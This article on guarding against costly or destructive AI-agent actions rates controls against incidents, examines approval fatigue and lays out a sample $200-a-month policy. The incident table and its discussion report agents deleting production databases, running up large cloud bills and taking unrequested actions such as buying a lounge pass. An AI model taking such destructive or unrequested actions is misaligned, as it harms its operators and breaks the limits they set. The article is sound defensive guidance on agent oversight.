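| Incident | Narrow key, separate account | Limits on resources and spending | Estimate and approval | Stopping rule | Check of the result | Clean-up |
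|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan, $6,531 | Limited | Prevented | Prevented | No effect | Limited | Limited |
| Stolen AWS keys, $14,000 | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Albergotti's top-ups, about $500 | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | No effect |
| Accounting agent, about $50,000 | No effect | Limited | Limited | Prevented | No effect | No effect |
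| Grigorev's course platform | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Replit database | Prevented | No effect | Prevented | No effect | Limited | No effect |
| PocketOS database | Prevented | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Approval is rated "no effect" for the course platform because Grigorev knew about the destroy command and let it run, but a request that listed the live database might have changed his mind. For PocketOS, approval would have worked only if the request had shown that the disk held customer data. The stopping rule would not have stopped the DN42 agent, because AWS accepted its requests for duplicate servers and nothing appeared to fail.

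Limits on resources and spending would have reduced all four bills but prevented none of the three deletions. An access key with narrow permissions, in a separate account, would have prevented the deletions, though it would have done little about the loops. An operator with time for only two controls should start with these, which don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment.

The table can't show how much useful work the controls would have blocked. These incidents became known because something went wrong, and there is no matching list of cases where a spending limit would have stopped useful work.

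### Do approvals defeat the purpose?

People give work to agents so they don't have to do it themselves. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, its operator spends 25 minutes a day answering, not counting the time lost to interruptions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they could barely control. Some users turn permission checks off instead. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started that way.

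Setting limits in advance reduces how often people are interrupted to approve purchases. If the agent's account can't rent large servers, nobody has to approve or refuse a request for one. Gong describes the aim as the widest range of actions that people can safely delegate, rather than as much freedom as possible for the agent.

In Yan's study, one group set such limits before the day began by choosing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who reviewed each action individually. The time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

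The main reason was that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which left participants to decide on each request as it came, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They approved more than the other groups did, perhaps because having set a rule made them feel that the agent was already under control, but the study can't confirm this.

A complete ban on looking at private data would have blocked every unrequested look without stopping any of the required work. Spending was harder to restrict, because a complete ban would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass. A rule that allowed payments only to the ride company would have permitted the ride and blocked the pass.

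Rules can also be too loose. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. For example, ten approvals for small servers are a poor reason to let an agent start any server without asking.

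*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested a fixed allowance of questions that an agent may put to its user. The allowance sensibly excludes required confirmations. When it runs out, the agent continues on its own judgement, which is fine for choosing the colour of a web page. But an agent should not make a purchase above the threshold unless the user has approved it.

### A policy for $200 a month

Suppose the owner of a small language school wants an agent to publish and update her class timetable. She allows it to spend $200 a month and to deploy but not delete. She gives it a separate account and a key that expires every evening. She limits model calls to $50 and everything else to $130, leaving $20 for charges that arrive after a limit takes effect. AWS's new project limit could enforce the $130 limit if it is available to her.

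Her time is worth $40 an hour and a review takes three minutes, so each review costs $2. She has no record of how often this agent makes mistakes, so she cautiously assumes an error rate of 5 per cent. Her approval threshold is $2 ÷ 0.05, or $40.

| Action | Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new version of the site | Allowed, and the previous version stays available | The hosting service |
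| Call a model | Allowed up to $5 a day and $50 a month | The gateway |
| Start a server | At most two at once, each costing no more than 5 cents an hour | The account's rules |
| Spend on servers or anything else | Ask if the total since her last approval would pass $40 | A program outside the agent |
| Start a subscription or use a new seller | Ask every time | The same program |
| Delete a server, disk, database, backup or domain | Never | The key's permissions |
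| Change keys, permissions or limits | Never | The key's permissions |
| Fail three times at the same step, or meet a request for payment | Stop and report | The harness |

When the agent starts a server, the program counts what it would cost to run until the end of the month. At 5 cents an hour, a server started on the first day of a 30-day month counts as $36, so the agent can start one without asking but needs approval for another. The $40 rule can interrupt her at most three times a month, because each interruption requires more than $40 of new spending and the limit is $130.

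The daily limit on model calls is meant to limit spending over weekends. If the agent gets stuck in a loop on Friday evening, it can spend at most $20 by Monday morning instead of the whole $50.

The "may not delete" rule also has to cover overwriting, since a new version of a website can destroy a student's record as completely as deleting it would. She keeps registrations in a database that the agent can read but not change. When the agent reports that it has updated the timetable, she opens the site on her phone and looks for a class she moved that morning.

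Because the agent can't delete anything, it will leave test servers behind. Each night, a small program with its own key stops any that have run for more than 24 hours, and on Fridays she goes through the provider's list and deletes the servers she doesn't need. A forgotten server then costs less than $3 plus storage, instead of $36.

This policy still lets the agent waste $200 in a bad month, so she should choose an amount she can afford to lose. Before the agent starts, she should also use its key to try to delete an empty disk and start a large server, and check that both requests fail.
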